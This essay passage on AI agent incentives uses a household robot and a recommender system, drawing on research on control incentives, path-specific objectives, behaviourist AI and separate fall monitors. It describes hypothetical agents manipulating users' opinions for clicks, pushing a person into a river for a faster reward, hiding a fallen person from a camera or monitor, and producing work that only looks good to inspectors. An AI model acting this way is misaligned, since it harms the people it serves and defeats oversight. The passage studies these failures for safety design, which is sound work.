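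Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect what she clicks on, so the system may gain by making her more emotional and therefore easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on her original preferences. The system can still use information about her opinions, but it gains nothing by changing them.

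For the incentive to exist, therefore, the agent must be able to affect the feature and its reward must depend on the feature, but the agent need not represent it. The earlier versions of the household robot illustrate this difference.

| Represents the fall | Reward depends on the fall | Can affect what happens to the person | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No, so it sees her and rolls on |
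| Yes | Yes | No | No, because it has no way to help |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it may call on every trip without looking |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it can call only when needed |

If an agent can already affect a feature, making its reward depend on that feature gives it an incentive to influence the feature. Standing to gain from a change doesn't create this incentive if the agent can't cause the change. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would gain if its opponent resigned at once but may have no way to make that happen.

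Leaving a feature out of the reward does not always remove the incentive to influence that feature, because the reward can still depend on it indirectly. The recommender can have an incentive to change opinions even though nobody rewards it for doing so. Perception can likewise contribute to an incentive when it triggers a response that lowers the reward. Suppose designers program the cup robot to stop for five minutes whenever its camera shows someone on the floor, but still deduct points for every minute. What the camera shows now affects the reward, so the robot can gain by shutting the door or taking a route that keeps the person out of view. The designers could fix this by not deducting points for the time the robot spends stopped.

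Representing people in detail can also make an agent better at influencing them, even if it doesn't give the agent a reason to. Narrow perception may therefore limit the damage from a bad incentive. But an agent that doesn't represent anyone's opinions can still learn by trial and error that certain posts bring more clicks.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the agent's incentive to influence a protected feature while leaving its perception intact. The method scores each action as if the feature had developed as it would under a default action. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 if it is clear. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent trained with this method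 plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long path.

The second agent still observes where the person is, and it takes the short path if he has fallen into the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers will often want an agent to adapt like this, but here the agent uses the man's position only to get an ice cream sooner. The method removes its reason to rescue him as well as its reason to harim him, because either would change his position. If designers protected a resident's physical condition in this way, the robot would have no reason to call for help.

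Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for features that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as political opinions. Whether someone is lying hurt on the floor is much easier to score than these. They also warn that an agent can change a feature without having any reason to. In a simulated recommender system, their method slowed drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

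### Machines that don't model minds

A more drastic proposal is to prevent an AI from understanding people in much detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user and might understand materials and machines extremely well, but can use only an approved class of simple models to represent minds. The name refers to the behaviourist psychology of B. F. Skinner's time, when scientists avoided discussing what went on inside people's minds.

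Such an AI would be less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also be less likely to commit "mindcrime". A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, so an AI could mistreat the model merely by using it to predict what the person would do.

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) adds that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI has no model of human judgement. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and people inspect the result. If the AI knows about transport but not about human judgement, a design that looks good to the inspectors is probably good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good. The paper compares this with a student who prepares from past tests instead of studying the subject. Similarly, a robot's evening report that everyone is well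 is better evidence if the robot has no model of what reassures the family.

They also point out that some mistakes are worse in an AI that models people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, the AI will pursue the opposite of what it should. That is probably less harmful when the objective concerns abstract puzzles than when it concerns what people want.

Paul Christiano objected, in a comment on the Arbital page, that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also argued that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, it would have a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble in other ways. The page concedes that the restriction is severe and would block obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value. To enforce it, designers would need to recognise every attempt to model a person, including attempts to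 model things that people partly influence.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that this is difficult even in their own example, since a transit system is for people to use. They expect an AI that learns from human text and video to be more likely to develop models of people than one that learns in an artificial environment. The vision-language models that now plan for research robots learned from such text and images. Designers who wanted a behaviourist household robot would have to keep knowledge of people out of its planning or start with a different model.

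But the robot can detect most falls from a person's posture, movement and breathing, without modelling what she believes or feels. Without that model, it would have more trouble telling someone who is hurt from someone who has lain down to think. It also couldn't correct for feedback based on a false belief, because it would need to know what the person believes. The case for a behaviourist AI therefore supports limiting what the robot infers about the people it sees, but only weakly supports preventing it from seeing them.

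### What people don't want a robot to see

People may also object to the robot seeing them at all. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a San Francisco pilot programme in which Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots. Technicians supervise the robots remotely, wearing goggles that show the robots' camera feeds, and Tau uses the recorded video to train its AI. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, warned that the cameras could capture personal items such as receipts and bills. Tau's chief executive answered that the company has full control over the data it collects, but this doesn't settle what the company should collect.

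A robot should not record every value-relevant feature of a situation. If a resident is crying alone behind a half-open door, that affects how good the situation is, but she may want nobody to know. A robot that recorded everything that matters to people would ignore their wish for privacy, which also matters to them.

Designers can meet part of this objection by choosing what the robot extracts from its sensors. The system that Kamo and colleagues tested processes images inside the camera unit and reduces each person to 18 points on the body. It can detect a fall from these points without reading the bills on a table. But the points are less likely to show whether somebody is bleeding, so a robot that kept only this data would be less useful to a neighbour who wanted to know how badly the person was hurt.

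Storing less also makes mistakes harder to find. The researchers also recorded video, and by watching it they found that the system had missed 35 falls. A household could allow recording for a trial period, but afterwards it would lose this way of checking whether the system had got worse. Consent is another difficulty. The study excluded people with severe dementia and anyone unable to give informed consent, some of whom may need monitoring more than the people who took part.

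Residents can also limit where a robot goes. According to Prothom Alo's *মানবাকৃতির রোবট সহকারী নাকি ঘরের ভেতরের চোখ*, the maker of the household robot Neo says that remote operators can look through its cameras only with the owner's permission, and that owners can set areas the robot may not enter. A bedroom is an obvious choice, but someone could fall there without anybody hearing. A resident might reasonably keep the robot out anyway and either accept that risk or wear an alarm pendant.

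### Leaving the noticing to something else

The robot can perceive only what it needs for its task if something else detects falls, such as a pendant, a ceiling camera, or a separate model that checks the robot's images. Farquhar and colleagues mention deliberately separate roles as a reason not to reward an agent for a feature, and compare this with asking judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

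A monitor that doesn't deliver cups doesn't have to keep delivery times short. Designers can also test it separately and replace it without retraining the robot. In the tests with *HomeGuard*, a monitor's warnings also helped a planner finish more tasks.

But a fixed monitor can't look behind a door. Kamo and colleagues left one fall out of their analysis because it happened outside the camera's view. A robot that did both jobs could go and look, as long as its reward gave it a reason to. With separate machines, the monitor would need a way to send the robot to look, and the robot would have to treat that as a task.

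A second observer also helps less if it misses the same things as the first. In the care home, the system caught 39 falls and the staff 21, so together they caught between 39 and 60 of the 74, depending on how many they both caught. A monitor that used the same vision model as the robot might make the same mistakes, such as taking a person for a rolled-up rug. A monitor with different sensors or training data would be more likely to catch what the robot missed, though its false alarms would add to the robot's.

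An alarm also helps only if somebody responds to it. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review of studies in hospitals and long-term care, found that the evidence doesn't confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries from falls. Of nine studies that measured how often people fell, only one showed a significant benefit. An alarm raised after a fall can't prevent that fall, but it may bring help sooner. An agent that both noticed hazards and acted on them could do more, for example by wiping up a puddle before anybody slipped on it.

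Separating the monitor from the robot can also create a new incentive. If the monitor's alarm stops the robot mid-delivery, the robot's reward depends on what the monitor detects. A robot that can affect detection, perhaps by shutting a door between the camera and the person, may earn more reward by doing so. Designers can put the camera inside the room, or score the robot as if no alarm had interrupted it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cautions that a causal influence diagram can rule out such a goal but cannot confirm it, so a path in the diagram is a reason to check what the robot does.

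People can watch for trouble instead of the agent and recognise kinds that no designer foresaw, but they are easily overstretched. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* describes continuous monitoring as a substantial physical and mental workload for care staff. In Kamo and colleagues' study, staff relied on seeing a fall, hearing a loud noise or being told, and they missed more than 70% of the falls. People who watch through a robot's cameras may notice more, but they also intrude more on privacy.

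Tau's technicians already do some of this work. They tell the robots where to vacuum, keep them away from people, and can make a robot lie down if something goes wrong. Tau plans to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029, when it expects the robots to be more self-sufficient. If Tau judges self-sufficiency by how well the robots clean, it could remove the only people who would notice someone on the floor in the next room.
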